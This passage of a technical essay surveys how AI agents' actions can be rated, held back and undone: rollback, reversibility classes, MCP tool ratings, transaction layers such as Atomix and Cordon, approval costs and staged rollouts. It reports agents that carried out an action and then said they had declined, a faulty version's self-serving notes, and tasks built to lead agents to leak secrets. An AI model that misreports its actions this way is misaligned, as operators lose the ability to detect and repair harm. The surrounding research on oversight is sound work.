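Each half of the method adds so little on its own that the gain could be due to chance, but together they add almost nine points. This makes sense because an agent that has used up the only sample can't finish the experiment, however well it understands its mistake, and an agent that gets the sample back without understanding its mistake may use it up again.

Yu and colleagues tested their method with three models on three sets of tasks, and it had the highest success rate in eight of the nine combinations. The exception was the strongest model on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and other tools. A method that keeps lessons without restoring anything succeeded on 52.6% of those questions, compared with 50.7% for theirs. They attribute this partly to a limit of 24 steps, which left the agent little time for a second attempt.

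These tasks took place in environments that software could restore. After a rollback, an agent should discard a claim only if the rollback also reversed what the claim describes. In the simulation, "I have used the sample" is false after a rollback, so the agent should drop it. In the shop, "I have paid invoice 2207" is still true after the agent returns to a checkpoint, and forgetting it causes the agent to pay the invoice again.

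The lessons in these experiments also came from a model that nobody had reason to distrust. When an operator withdraws a faulty version, the lessons that version recorded may reflect the same fault. For example, a version that paid too many refunds might have noted that customers are happiest when it doesn't check their receipts, and the earlier model could act on that note.

Suppose the new version of the shop's assistant saved 400 notes in the 40 minutes it ran. Of these, 320 record things customers told it, such as a preference for Saturday deliveries, 50 record the refunds it paid, and 30 contain its own conclusions, including the one about the warranty. If the shop deletes all 400, customers will have to repeat themselves, and the assistant could pay the same refunds again. If the shop keeps them all, the assistant will keep promising a five-year warranty.

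The shop should therefore check the refund records against its bank statement and then keep them. It should probably keep the customers' preferences too. It can set aside the 30 conclusions until somebody has read them, which might take half an hour, and pause every task the new version scheduled.

All this works only if the software labelled each note with its type and the version that wrote it. The time of writing is a poor substitute, because the old version was serving the other 190,000 customers during the same 40 minutes. At the same rate per customer, it would have saved 7,600 notes, and somebody would have to find the 30 doubtful ones among 8,000.

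## Rating actions by whether they can be undone

Labels on the assistant's notes help the shop after a rollback, but labeling each action by whether anyone can undo its result would help before the tool call. Software could use these labels to let an agent read orders freely but make it wait before paying an invoice. Researchers in automated planning were working on such labels long before language models could use tools.

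### A path back to the start

Automated planning is the branch of computer science concerned with finding sequences of actions that lead from a starting state to a goal. Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021), in *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, use a simple planning language in which a state is the set of facts true at one moment. An action can happen only when its preconditions are true, and it adds some facts to the state and deletes others.

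An action is reversible if further actions can lead back to the state before it. If one fixed sequence does this no matter which state in a set S the action was taken from, the action is uniformly S-reversible, and the sequence is its reverse plan.

The answer can depend heavily on S. Suppose the shop's agent can mark a paid order for express delivery, which adds the fact `express`, and can also remove that fact.

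- An order that is only `paid` becomes `paid, express`, and removing `express` returns it to `paid`.
- An order that was already `paid, express` stays the same when the agent marks it. Removing `express` then leaves it as `paid`, and the customer loses the fast delivery they had asked for.

After the agent marks both orders as express, they look identical, so no single reverse plan works for both. Marking an order as express is uniformly reversible if S contains only orders that aren't yet express, but not if S contains all paid orders. An agent that had recorded each order's earlier state could still choose the right plan for each one.

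Checking whether an action has a reverse plan that works from every possible state is NP-complete, even if the plan has to be reasonably short, so no known method is fast in every case.

The definition also covers only the facts someone chose to list. If the list leaves out whether a customer has read an email, deleting the email from the shop's records could count as a complete reversal. The definition also gives only a yes-or-no answer, so losing one file counts the same as losing a thousand.

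### How many options an action removes

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed a measure of degree. They were working on agents that learn by trial and error from rewards. An agent that earns a reward for crossing a room quickly has no reason to walk around a vase, so they subtract a penalty for side effects:

reward − β · d(s; s′)

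Here s is the current state, s′ is a baseline state, d measures the difference between them, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

An obvious choice for d is whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. But breaking one vase already makes the baseline unreachable, so the penalty is at its maximum and the agent can break 99 more for nothing. Relative reachability instead asks how many states the agent has put out of reach:

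d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

S is now the set of all states, and |S| is the number of states. R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. In the simplest version, R is 1 if the agent can get there and 0 if it can't. The formula adds up the losses over every state x and ignores gains.

Two vases, each intact or broken, have four possible states. The baseline is the state with both intact, from which the agent can reach all four.

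| Vases broken | States still reachable | Penalty for an unreachable baseline | Relative reachability penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| one | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| both | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

Breaking a second vase now adds to the penalty, but only half as much as breaking the first. Each further vase adds half as much as the one before, so the tenth adds about 0.001. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people value, which might help with this.

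The baseline matters as much as the measure. If the baseline is the starting state, an agent in a sushi restaurant may take a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer eating it, because eating is irreversible. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a belt may collect the reward and then put the vase back to be smashed. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare each action with doing nothing at that step.

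Flo, a contributor to the Alignment Newsletter, objects that this stepwise baseline ignores delayed effects and gives an agent no incentive to offset them once they have started. Krakovna and colleagues account for delayed effects by simulating what follows from each state, but the missing incentive is harder to fix. An agent that had scheduled a wrong email for Friday would not reduce its penalty by cancelling it on Thursday, because the baseline is doing nothing on Thursday, which lets the email go out.

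The experiments are now mainly of historical interest. In one, an agent on a small grid had to push a box aside to reach its goal, and the shortest route left the box stuck in a corner. Agents with the simpler penalty took that route whatever the baseline, while agents with relative reachability avoided it. Calculating relative reachability requires a perfect simulator and a comparison of every pair of states, so it is impractical for anything much larger than such a grid, including a shop and its customers, whose states nobody could list in full.

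### Four classes and a lower bound

Recent work on language-model agents sorts actions into a few classes instead. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, are interested in users who change their minds while an agent is working. They use four classes:

- **Idempotent (I):** the action changes nothing in the outside world, such as reading a file. This is narrower than the usual meaning of the word.
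- **Reversible (R):** another action undoes it exactly, as deleting a new file undoes creating it.
- **Compensable (K):** it has no exact inverse, but a further action makes the result acceptable. Their examples are correcting an email and cancelling a ticket for a fee.
- **Irreversible (X):** no compensation exists, or it costs too much. A settled payment is one example.

If an earlier action conflicts with the user's new instructions, it needs no repair if it is an I action and only its inverse if it is an R action. A K action requires compensation that even a cleverer agent could not avoid, and an X action makes it impossible to satisfy the new instructions fully. These consequences follow from the definitions.

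Zhai and colleagues then define ρ as the share of an agent's available tools that are in class I or R. They state that in a run of n actions, the expected number with an unavoidable cost is at least

(1 − ρ)n.

For 50 actions and ρ = 0.9, that is 0.1 × 50 = 5.

This holds if the agent uses its tools evenly, but not in general, because ρ counts tools and n counts actions. Suppose the shop's agent has ten tools, nine for reading and editing private drafts and one for sending emails. If it calls each tool five times, it sends five emails, as the formula predicts. If it spends all 50 calls researching kettles, it sends none, which is below the supposed minimum. If it answers customers all day, it might send 25.

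The paper's own case study is a counterexample to the formula. The agent had taken nine steps when the user changed their mind. With ρ at 0.25, the formula gives at least 6.75 costly actions, but the agent had taken only one.

A better estimate is nq, where q is the share of calls to K or X tools. Even this is too high, because an action causes a problem only if it conflicts with the new instructions. If the shop's agent sends five emails and the customer's change of mind affects one, the shop has to send one correction.

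The classes can still be useful without the bound. Zhai and colleagues had an agent go back to just before the earliest conflicting K or X action, keeping its earlier work. In tests with simulated tools and the model DeepSeek-V3, this discarded 0.78 steps per run, compared with 11.41 for undoing everything and starting again, and the results were about as good. But where ρ was 0.5 or lower, an agent that carried on under the new instructions scored at least as well, so the method did not improve quality when most tools were hard to undo.

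### Five classes for 536 tools

Waghmare and Sufi used a similar scheme to rate 536 real tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI models to outside programs. The examples in this table come from the invented shop.

| Class | When it applies | Example | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | nothing outside changes | reading an order | 333 (62%) |
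| R1, restorable | exact restoration is possible | editing a private draft after saving a copy | 31 (6%) |
| R2, compensable | a known further action gives an acceptable result at a limited cost | cancelling a courier for a fixed fee | 18 (3%) |
| R3, hard to recover | recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | changing who can open the customer database | 39 (7%) |
| R4, irreversible | information reaches outsiders, or something is lost for good | emailing a customer | 115 (21%) |

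R4 contains more than half of the 203 tools that change anything, yet Anthropic found that only about 0.8% of agents' tool calls appeared irreversible. Part of the gap again comes from counting tools rather than calls, since an agent may read 100 files for every email it sends. Waghmare and Sufi also rate cautiously, giving each tool the class of its broadest effect and counting any call the software doesn't recognise as R4. Rules can lower the class for particular uses, for example if the software confirms that it has saved a private file before the agent edits it, but no rule can do so for a disclosure.

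An action's class also depends on the definitions. Zhai and colleagues call an email compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction, but Waghmare and Sufi call it irreversible because the recipient has received it. The classes don't measure harm. A thank-you note to a customer is R4, though it does less harm than some R2 actions.

### Disagreements about the labels

MCP already lets toolmakers attach hints about whether a tool only reads, can destroy data or reaches outside systems. Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into their classes for the 481 tools they could compare. The resulting class differed from their own rating for 118 tools (24.5%). It was higher for 85 of them and lower for 33.

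Some disagreement was inevitable, because no combination of hints translates to R2. But ten tools that Waghmare and Sufi rated R4 had hints marking them as read-only. If those ratings are right, a system relying on the hints would wrongly let an agent use these tools freely.

The ratings are only drafts, which Waghmare and Sufi made with AI assistance. To check them, Sufi reviewed 150 tools and rated 148. Sufi's ratings matched the drafts for 75 tools (51%), were higher for 67 and were lower for six.

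| Draft class | Tools rated in the review | Same class as the draft |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | 34 | 28 |
| R1 | 31 | 1 |
| R2 | 16 | 5 |
| R3 | 33 | 11 |
| R4 | 34 | 30 |

The review's ratings matched the draft's for 58 of the 68 tools at the two extremes, but for only 17 of the 80 in between, in R1 and R2. The review deliberately included every R1 and R2 tool but only some of the others, so the 51% understates agreement across the whole list. Weighting each class by its true size would raise the figure to about 74%.

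Neither number measures how accurate the ratings are. Sufi, one of the paper's two authors, approved AI-proposed ratings in batches for 139 of the tools. Still, the pattern makes sense, because most people would agree that reading an order changes nothing and that nobody can unsend an email. For the classes in between, they have to decide who is available to do the repair and whether an outsider might have noticed the change. The review tended toward the worse answer and moved 30 of the 31 tools out of R1 into a higher class.

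### Testing the undo

Waghmare and Sufi also tried undoing some actions. In the file tests, an agent edited a text file, and in some cases someone else edited it afterwards. Waghmare and Sufi compared three ways of removing the agent's edit.

| Later edit | Restore the saved copy | Restore only if nothing has changed since | Merge the versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | original restored | original restored | original restored |
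| in another paragraph | later edit lost | no action | only the agent's edit removed |
| on the same line | later edit lost | no action | no action |

Restoring the saved copy always brought back the original text, so a test that checked only the text would have passed. Restoring the shop's snapshot would have lost valid orders in the same way.

The next tests used Git, which records successive versions of a project as commits. The draft list rates making a commit as R1, and the documented undo usually worked. But when the commit completed a merge of two lines of work, the undo restored the files and lost the record that a merge had been in progress. If a colleague had committed something in the meantime, the same command removed the colleague's commit, which was now the latest, and left the agent's in place.

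An agent created a table in a SQLite database, and the undo deleted it. This worked unless someone had added a row to the table before the undo, in which case they lost that row too. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent started.

Changing existing rows was rated R4, and SQLite's rollback command couldn't undo it because the change had already committed before the tool call returned. But if the software had saved the old values, it could write them back, and it correctly left a row alone if someone had changed it since. Some actions were therefore easier to undo than their ratings suggested, and others were harder.

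Waghmare and Sufi chose these small tests, usually with two or four files or databases each, to check particular claims. They show how an undo can go wrong but not how often. The later edits came one at a time, so the tests did not cover someone saving a change during the undo.

### Scoring a chain of actions

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, give each action a score from 0 to 1. A person first writes down how the tools in a given business relate to one another, choosing from five relations:

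| Relation | Score |
|---|---|
| another tool exactly reverses this one | w |
| the action is reversible while some condition holds | w if it holds now, otherwise 0 |
| another tool compensates for it at a loss | w × (1 − loss) |
| it uses up something irreplaceable | 0 |
| it has an effect outside the system | 0 |

The weight w is the person's confidence in the entry. When an agent proposes a change, the software searches these relations for a sequence that would undo it, and gives the sequence the score of its weakest step. It blocks the change if it finds no sequence or if the score is below 0.80.

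Suppose an agent is about to move a passenger to another flight. The airline can move the passenger back for a fee, so the person enters a loss of 0.10 and a weight of 0.95. The score is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, and the change goes ahead. If the agent also has to email a voucher, that step scores 0, so the whole sequence also scores 0.

Scoring a sequence by its weakest step prevents many safe steps from hiding one dangerous one, but it ignores losses that add up. Ten changes that each lose 10% would together score 0.855, the same as one such change. The software calculates a total loss, but only to choose between undo sequences that have already passed.

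Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on simulated customer-service conversations for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. They ran each of six models 150 times per business. POLAR raised the average task score in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. In the airline conversations, the four weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1, while the two stronger ones lost 0.07 and 0.12. In the shop conversations, five of the six models scored lower with POLAR.

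The gains may have little to do with the scores. In a separate test of one model on the airline tasks, Kang and colleagues kept only the relation for exact reversal, which no airline tool has, so the software blocked nearly every change. The model gained 0.087 points, compared with 0.080 under the full system. Presumably, the correct outcome in some airline tasks is for the agent to refuse a change, so any block helps a weak model that would have made it.

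In the shop, POLAR most often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered goods. These are hard to reverse, but a customer who asks to return a kettle wants the return to go through. The task score doesn't measure prevented harm, and nobody checked whether the 1,745 blocked actions would have been mistakes.

### Whether agents take more care

Ratings would matter less if agents were already more careful with actions they can't undo. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should go ahead with one version of each task and decline or ask about the other, which contains a single problem, such as a missing detail or conflicting records. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pair right.

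The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs. The models correctly held back in 58.5% of the problem tasks that called for a change and 61.8% of those that called only for reading and reporting, so they were no more careful when a task involved changing something. But many changes are easy to undo, so this is only indirect evidence about irreversible ones.

Seven models cancelled a customer's flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 115 runs (2.6%), an agent carried out the action or produced the report and then said it had declined, so an operator who read only the agent's messages would not have known there was anything to repair.

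Newer models do better when their tools return a warning. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to carry out irreversible requests, such as cancelling the flight reservation for Sophia Silva. Sometimes two reservations matched that name.

| What the search returned | 36 earlier models acted | Three newest models acted |
|---|---|---|
| the only matching reservation | 80% | 96–100% |
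| both matching reservations | 20% | 0% |
| one reservation, and a note that there are two | 54% | 0% |
| one of two reservations, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |

The newest models, including Claude Opus 5.5, opened the second reservation whenever the search gave a count. When nothing indicated that there was a second one, they cancelled the one they saw, a mistake they could have avoided only by questioning every request. In a simulated shop, Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and postal code, and the search returned the wrong customer first. Two of the newest models then changed the wrong account in about one conversation in five.

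Zhao and colleagues also told 13 of the earlier models that the action was reversible and gave them a tool for restoring the record. Models that had held back acted more often, so they did respond to reversibility when a tool's description mentioned it. But an undo tool is of little use to a customer who doesn't know that anything might be wrong, and of the 12 models that acted despite the count of two, 11 told the user about the other record in at most half of those runs.

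Even reading can close off an option. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) describes a game in which an agent can travel back in time once but can't change any fact it has already read. Four of the five models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, read the record they should have avoided in a quarter to three quarters of games. A reminder attached to every record prevented most of these mistakes, though not for the oldest model. The game is artificial, but opening a link that works only once can't be undone either, and a scheme that rates all reading as harmless would let an agent use up the link.

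Developers may not notice such habits, because common tests don't measure them. According to Ding and colleagues, the tests they reviewed count a payment or deletion as correct if it completes the task, whether or not the agent kept the information needed to repair it.

### Why a rating can change within minutes

The same tool call can be rated R1, R2 or R3, depending on what happens after it. Suppose the shop's agent means to cut the price of a kettle from £40 to £36 but enters £4, and the shop has a record of the old price. Until someone loads the page, the change meets all the conditions for exact restoration, so it is R1. Once a customer has ordered a kettle for £4, the shop has to cancel the order and perhaps offer a voucher, which is R2 if the customer accepts. After the kettle has left the warehouse, the shop needs the customer to send it back, which is R3.

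Some actions can also be undone only for a limited time, for example until the deadline for recalling a bank transfer passes or a file service deletes its old versions.

A rating depends on permissions because it applies to a particular person or program. If the agent can change prices but not cancel orders, the £4 order is R3 for the agent and R2 for its manager. Likewise, Railway could restore PocketOS's database when PocketOS's founder could not. The rating can also depend on the software. When Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text in a simple form, reopening the tab restored the text in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari.

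Whether an outsider will see the result is the hardest part to rate in advance. The shop can check its page-view log a minute after changing the price, but beforehand it can only guess how soon someone will look. A more useful label than R1 would therefore include its conditions: "restorable by anyone who can edit prices, until the first customer opens the page."

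## Holding back and reversing agent actions at run time

A label such as "restorable until the first customer opens the page" helps only if some software reads it before the agent acts. Several research groups have built software that sits between an agent and its tools, holds back actions that can wait, and keeps a way to reverse those that can't. Most of it borrows from Gray's database transactions, and the hard part with agents is deciding when it is safe to commit.

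### Atomix

Most agent frameworks carry out a tool call as soon as the agent makes it. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, argue that this causes trouble when several agents change the same records, or when one agent tries several plans in parallel and keeps only the best. Their software, Atomix, works like this:

1. It gives each tool call an epoch, a number that marks the call's place in the order of work. It also groups related calls into transactions.
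2. Each resource, such as a file or a hotel's bookings, has a marker called a frontier. It starts at 0 and rises as agents complete their work on that resource.
3. Changes that can wait, such as edits to a local file, go into a buffer that other transactions can't see. Calls to most outside services run at once, and Atomix records how to compensate for them. Irreversible actions, such as emails, wait for explicit confirmation.
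4. A transaction with epoch e can commit only when frontier(r) ≥ e for every resource r that it touches.
5. If the transaction fails, Atomix discards the buffered changes and runs the compensations in reverse order. It tries a failing compensation up to three times, then logs it for a person to deal with.

Suppose agent A has epoch 5, agent B has epoch 6, and both change the shop's kettle stock. B may finish first, but it can't commit until A is done. If B changes only the toaster stock, it doesn't have to wait for A.

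In the main example from Mohammadi and colleagues, an agent explores three itineraries for the same trip in parallel. It makes real reservations, because it can't otherwise be sure of prices and availability, but only one set should survive. With invented figures and a budget of £600, the three branches might turn out as follows:

| Branch | Finishes after | Price | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 seconds | £640 | over budget, cancelled |
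| B | 15 seconds | £580 | cancelled |
| C | 40 seconds | £520 | kept |

Software that took the first acceptable plan would choose B and might leave C's reservations in place. Atomix doesn't advance the marker for an airline or hotel until every branch has finished or given up its attempt there. After 40 seconds, the program coordinating the branches can compare all three and choose C. Atomix then cancels the reservations in A and B, and C's confirmation email can go out.

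If a hotel in branch A keeps a £20 cancellation fee, the trip costs £540, which is still cheaper than B. If a cancellation only partly works, the fallback is to email or phone the hotel. A branch could not undo the purchase of a non-refundable ticket, so such a purchase has to wait for approval.

### What the tie with snapshots means

Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix on 30 tasks from each of three benchmarks. Agents use websites in WebArena and desktop programs in OSWorld, while τ-bench simulates a shop's customer service. The agents ran on Claude 4.0 Sonnet in OSWorld and on GPT-4o in the other two. The researchers made each tool call fail with 30% probability.

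| Method | WebArena | OSWorld | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 57.2% | 37.0% | 53.5% |
| restore a snapshot and retry | 53.2% | 37.1% | 41.0% |
| compensate, but don't retry | 7.8% | 0.5% | 7.7% |
| carry out every call at once | 3.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The bottom two rows show very poor results, but neither method could retry. With a 30% fault rate, the chance of getting through ten calls without a fault is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so both methods were almost certain to fail. Real fault rates are usually between 1% and 10%. Even at 5%, these two methods completed 10% or less of web tasks, compared with 60% for Atomix, though that test had only ten tasks.

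The comparison with snapshots is more informative. Atomix and snapshot rollback both go back and try again, and they practically tied on the first two benchmarks. In a separate simulated test, when Mohammadi and colleagues kept the retries and compensations but stopped waiting for the markers, the agents completed 93% of tasks, compared with 90% under the full system. The markers therefore seem not to help agents recover from faults. Atomix did better than snapshot rollback on τ-bench, perhaps because those tasks are longer, but the margins of error overlap slightly.

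A company with a single agent that does one thing at a time, in an environment it can copy, would probably get most of the benefit from ordinary snapshots, but it would still need a way to hold back emails. In 600 simulated runs that should have sent 1,200 emails, the snapshot method sent 1,351 because it resent some after restoring. Atomix released none before confirmation. The version without markers or retries also released none early, so this result comes from the rule that emails must wait for confirmation.

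The markers help when several agents work at the same time. When two to eight agents updated a shared counter, the total was always right with Atomix and always wrong without the markers. Atomix also left no stray files from parallel branches that lost, whereas the other methods left 40 across 20 tasks. Mohammadi and colleagues did not test an ordinary lock, which lets only one agent at a time change a record and might have worked just as well.

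### Cordon

Atomix determines when a group of actions may commit, but it doesn't check whether they make sense together. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent investigating an outage. The agent reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them, and prepares a message to the team's chat channel. Reading logs and messaging the team are both routine, but together they may leak the key.

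Their system, Cordon, treats the whole task as one transaction.

1. The agent changes a shadow copy of the files. It can see its own changes, but nobody outside the task can.
2. Outgoing messages and requests go into an outbox.
3. Cordon records which earlier results each new result came from. A summary of a secret file still counts as secret, even if the key no longer appears in it word for word.
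4. Before releasing anything, Cordon checks the whole record against its rules. One rule is that nothing derived from a secret may go to an unauthorised destination. Another limits how many files a task can delete.
5. If the task passes, Cordon copies the changes to the real files and sends the messages. If it fails, Cordon discards both. It can also ask a person, whose approval covers one particular action and destination for a limited time.

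Chen, Dong and colleagues built 45 tasks that each led an agent to break a rule. Without protection, the agent completed the forbidden action in all 45. Versions of existing defences, such as filters on outgoing text, stopped 14 of these actions, detected 5 too late and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45 before anything took effect.

This is good evidence that tracing a whole task can catch things that checking single calls misses. The perfect score is less convincing, because the same researchers chose the tasks, wrote the rules and built their own versions of the rival defences. A real agent will also make mistakes that no rule describes.

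They also measured how long the tasks took, including the wait for approval.

| Setup | Average time per task | Approvals over 45 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| no Cordon | 25.6 seconds | 0 |
| Cordon, every request approved | 31.4 seconds | 45 |
| Cordon, risky requests rejected | 23.6 seconds | 36 |
| Cordon, some of each | 31.1 seconds | 40 |

Approving every request made the tasks 23% slower, while rejecting risky requests made them 7.5% faster because the agent stopped sooner. Excluding the wait for approval, all three Cordon setups were about a quarter faster than the unprotected agent. The wait must therefore have averaged only about 12 seconds when every request was approved, whereas a busy approver might take an hour.

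Cordon issued nearly one approval request per task, but all of these tasks were risky. On ordinary tasks from two standard benchmarks, agents did as well with Cordon as without it (90.0% against 87.5% on one, and 100% in both cases on the other). Chen, Dong and colleagues don't report how many approvals those ordinary tasks required, which is the number a business would most want, because nearly all of its agents' work is presumably harmless.

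### Who writes the compensations

Atomix relies on developers to write a compensation for each tool. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) has a language model write them. Once a traveller has approved an itinerary, the model creates one agent to make each booking and another that can cancel it. The system checks these agents before it starts. If a booking fails, the system cancels the earlier ones in reverse order, confirms that its state is consistent, and makes a new plan. It goes back to a person only if no new plan meets the traveller's requirements.

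That consistency check is the natural place to discover a failed cancellation, but it would have to query the hotel, because the system's own records could show the booking as cancelled while the hotel still expects a guest.

In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) tested SagaLLM on a scheduling problem in which machines break down permanently. Without a limit on replanning, it made ten new plans and ran about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before giving up. The figure may not be typical, because they had to repair SagaLLM's code to run it and were comparing it with their own system. Unnecessary compensations cost nothing in a simulation, but in real use a hotel, for example, may charge for each cancellation.

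Perera and colleagues' system, RAC, first looks for compensations that developers have supplied, and asks a language model only if it finds none. Ordinary code then runs the compensations in reverse order. If one fails, RAC stops and reports the error to the user. If RAC can't find a compensation for a tool, it assumes that the tool has no side effects. They call this a simplifying assumption, but it is wrong for any tool that sends emails.

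A more capable model doesn't necessarily help. In the hardest test, an agent had to book flights for three people. The third booking always failed, so the agent had to cancel the first two. RAC succeeded in two of three runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash and none of three with GPT-5.4.

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, avoid the problem of missing compensations by refusing any action that has no undo. STRATUS is a group of agents that repair faults in cloud services. If an agent tries to delete a file, the software moves the file to backup storage instead. A repair can include up to 20 commands, and STRATUS scores the state of the service before and after it:

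severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service guarantees + w₃ × lost capacity

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each problem counts. If the severity has gone up, ordinary code undoes the commands, starting with the last. In one example, a bad repair raises the severity from 15 to 30, and the undo brings it back to 15.

Using GPT-4o, STRATUS fixed nine of 13 simulated faults when it could undo failed repairs and retry. It fixed two when it had only one attempt, and three when it could retry but not undo, because each failed repair left the service harder to fix.

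Chen, Pan and colleagues prove that the severity never ends up above its starting level. The proof covers only the state between repairs, so customers could still experience the severity of 30 during a bad repair. It also assumes that every undo restores the earlier state exactly, and the guarantee no longer holds if one fails. They acknowledge that perfect undo remains difficult where a service interacts with outside systems.

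Several companies now use agents for this kind of work. According to *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of the field, every report of such use comes from the company that built the agent, and nobody has independently replicated the results.

### Actions that cannot wait

Gray could delay the cash dispenser because nothing else in the transaction depended on the customer having the notes. But an agent often needs the result of one action before it can take the next. Suppose the shop's assistant arranges a return by booking a courier and then emailing the customer the tracking number. If the booking is held in an outbox, there is no tracking number yet, so the assistant can't finish the email.

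The shop could let the booking go ahead and cancel it if something goes wrong later, as Atomix would. It could also split the return into two tasks and check each one, but by the second check the courier may be on the way. The best solution, if the courier offers it, is a provisional booking that lapses unless the shop confirms it.

Conversations are harder still, because every reply to a customer is an external effect and the assistant must send it to learn what the customer wants next. The shop can check each reply first, but it can't hold them all until the conversation is over. If a reply gives the wrong warranty terms, the customer will receive them before the shop can check the whole task.

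Delaying an action helps only if somebody or something recognises the mistake. A rule like Cordon's might have stopped the assistant from showing 12 addresses to strangers, because each address came from one customer's record and was going to another customer. The 40 warranty emails contained no secrets and went to the right people, so catching them would have required a rule that compares warranty claims with the product catalogue. The shop probably wouldn't have written that rule before the first complaint.

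### Waiting for a stalled agent

Holding work back can also let one agent delay the others. In Atomix, if an agent hangs, its marker stops rising, and every later transaction on the same resource has to wait. The shop's canary took 600 orders in 40 minutes, or 15 a minute. If all orders shared one marker, and one order hung for ten minutes before the shop's software gave up on it, 150 orders would be waiting. With a separate marker for each product, only customers who wanted the product in the hung order would have to wait.

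A shorter time limit would reduce the queue, but an agent that exceeds it may be slow rather than stuck. If the software moves the marker on and the agent then finishes its work, its change arrives after later ones have committed, which the markers are meant to prevent. STRATUS limits the problem by capping the length of each repair, though it lets only one agent make changes at a time.

### The cost of approvals

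Suppose a person at the shop had to approve all 300 emails and 50 refunds, at 30 seconds each. Checking 40 minutes of the assistant's work would take 175 minutes, so the shop would need five people to keep up. Checking only the refunds would take 25 minutes, which one person could manage.

Not every step needs approval. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, examined where agents went wrong in simulated airline and shop tasks. Each extra mistake in an action that changed something cut the odds of completing the task by up to 92% for the airline and 96% for the shop. Mistakes in other steps, such as looking up an order, made little or no difference. They measured task completion, not lasting harm, but their results support concentrating checks on actions that change something.

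The shop could go further and check only the larger refunds. If p is the chance that a refund is wrong, d the chance that the approver notices, L the loss from a wrong refund and c the cost of checking, an approval is worthwhile when

p × d × L > c.

A 30-second check by an employee paid £15 an hour costs 12.5 pence. If one refund in 100 is wrong and the approver notices 80% of the mistakes, the shop should check refunds above about £16. If a tired approver notices only 20%, the threshold rises to £62.50, and the shop's £40 refunds are no longer worth checking.

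So what the approver sees matters a great deal, as it did when Citibank mistakenly paid Revlon's lenders. If the shop's approval screen only asks whether to refund £40, a busy employee will probably click "yes". The screen should also show what the customer bought, what they asked for, and whether the shop has already refunded them.

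## What lasting effects mean for staged rollouts

An approver can catch mistakes only in the actions they check. An operator can also release a new version in stages to limit how many actions it takes if it is faulty. A canary release is the first stage, and each later stage gives the new version to more users if the previous one went well.

### How many lasting effects a withdrawn release leaves

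A simple multiplication gives the number of lasting effects, N, that a withdrawn release leaves behind:

N = s × a × t × q

Here a is the number of actions the whole service takes per minute, and s is the share of traffic that goes to the new version. t is the number of minutes from the start of the release until the rollback is complete, and q is the fraction of actions that are irreversible.

Suppose a service takes 1,000 actions a minute, gives a new version 5% of its traffic, and finishes rolling it back after 40 minutes. The new version takes 50 actions a minute, or 2,000 in all. If 2% of them are irreversible, 40 lasting effects remain. An immediate full release would have left 800 over the same 40 minutes.

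The 2% is an assumption. With the 0.8% that Anthropic measured, the canary would leave 16. Many of the 40 may be harmless, but the operator still has to check them all.

Google reasons the same way about failed requests, assuming for simplicity that traffic is steady. A release at a quiet hour would leave fewer lasting effects but might miss faults that appear only under heavy load.

The 40 minutes include the time it takes to notice the fault. AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* recommends starting a new version of an agent at 5–10% of traffic and being able to restore the old one in under five minutes. If the rollback takes five of the 40 minutes, 35 of the 40 lasting effects happen before anyone starts it, and even an instant rollback would prevent only the other five.

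Shrinking the canary may help less than the formula implies, because a smaller canary takes longer to reveal a fault. If the operator needs 2,000 actions to detect the fault, a 1% canary has to run for 200 minutes and leaves the same 40 effects. A smaller canary does help when the fault is obvious from the first few actions.

### What a small canary does not limit

The formula counts a thank-you email and a deleted database as one effect each. Suppose one action in 10,000 destroys the database that all customers share. The chance of losing it is about 18% over the canary's 2,000 actions, compared with 98% over the 40,000 actions of a full release. The canary makes the loss much less likely, but if it happens, every customer loses their data, not just the 5% who had the new version.

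Harm that appears late can also escape the limit. According to Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?*, the canary stage usually lasts from a few hours to a day and can reveal only obvious problems, such as a fivefold increase in crashes. OpenAI's flattering update looked good in its early trial, and the company took weeks to document the Medicare break-in.

Suppose the service that takes 1,000 actions a minute runs continuously, and its operator discovers a fault after ten days.

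| Days | Share of traffic | Lasting effects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1,440 |
| 2 | 25% | 7,200 |
| 3–10 | 100% | 230,400 |

The staged release caused 239,040 lasting effects, compared with 288,000 for an immediate full release, so releasing in stages prevented only 17% of the lasting effects. Keeping the canary at 5% for all ten days would have prevented 95%. But nobody knew beforehand that the fault would take ten days to appear, and a company that releases a new version every day can't hold each one back that long without running several canaries at once.

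### The value of waiting

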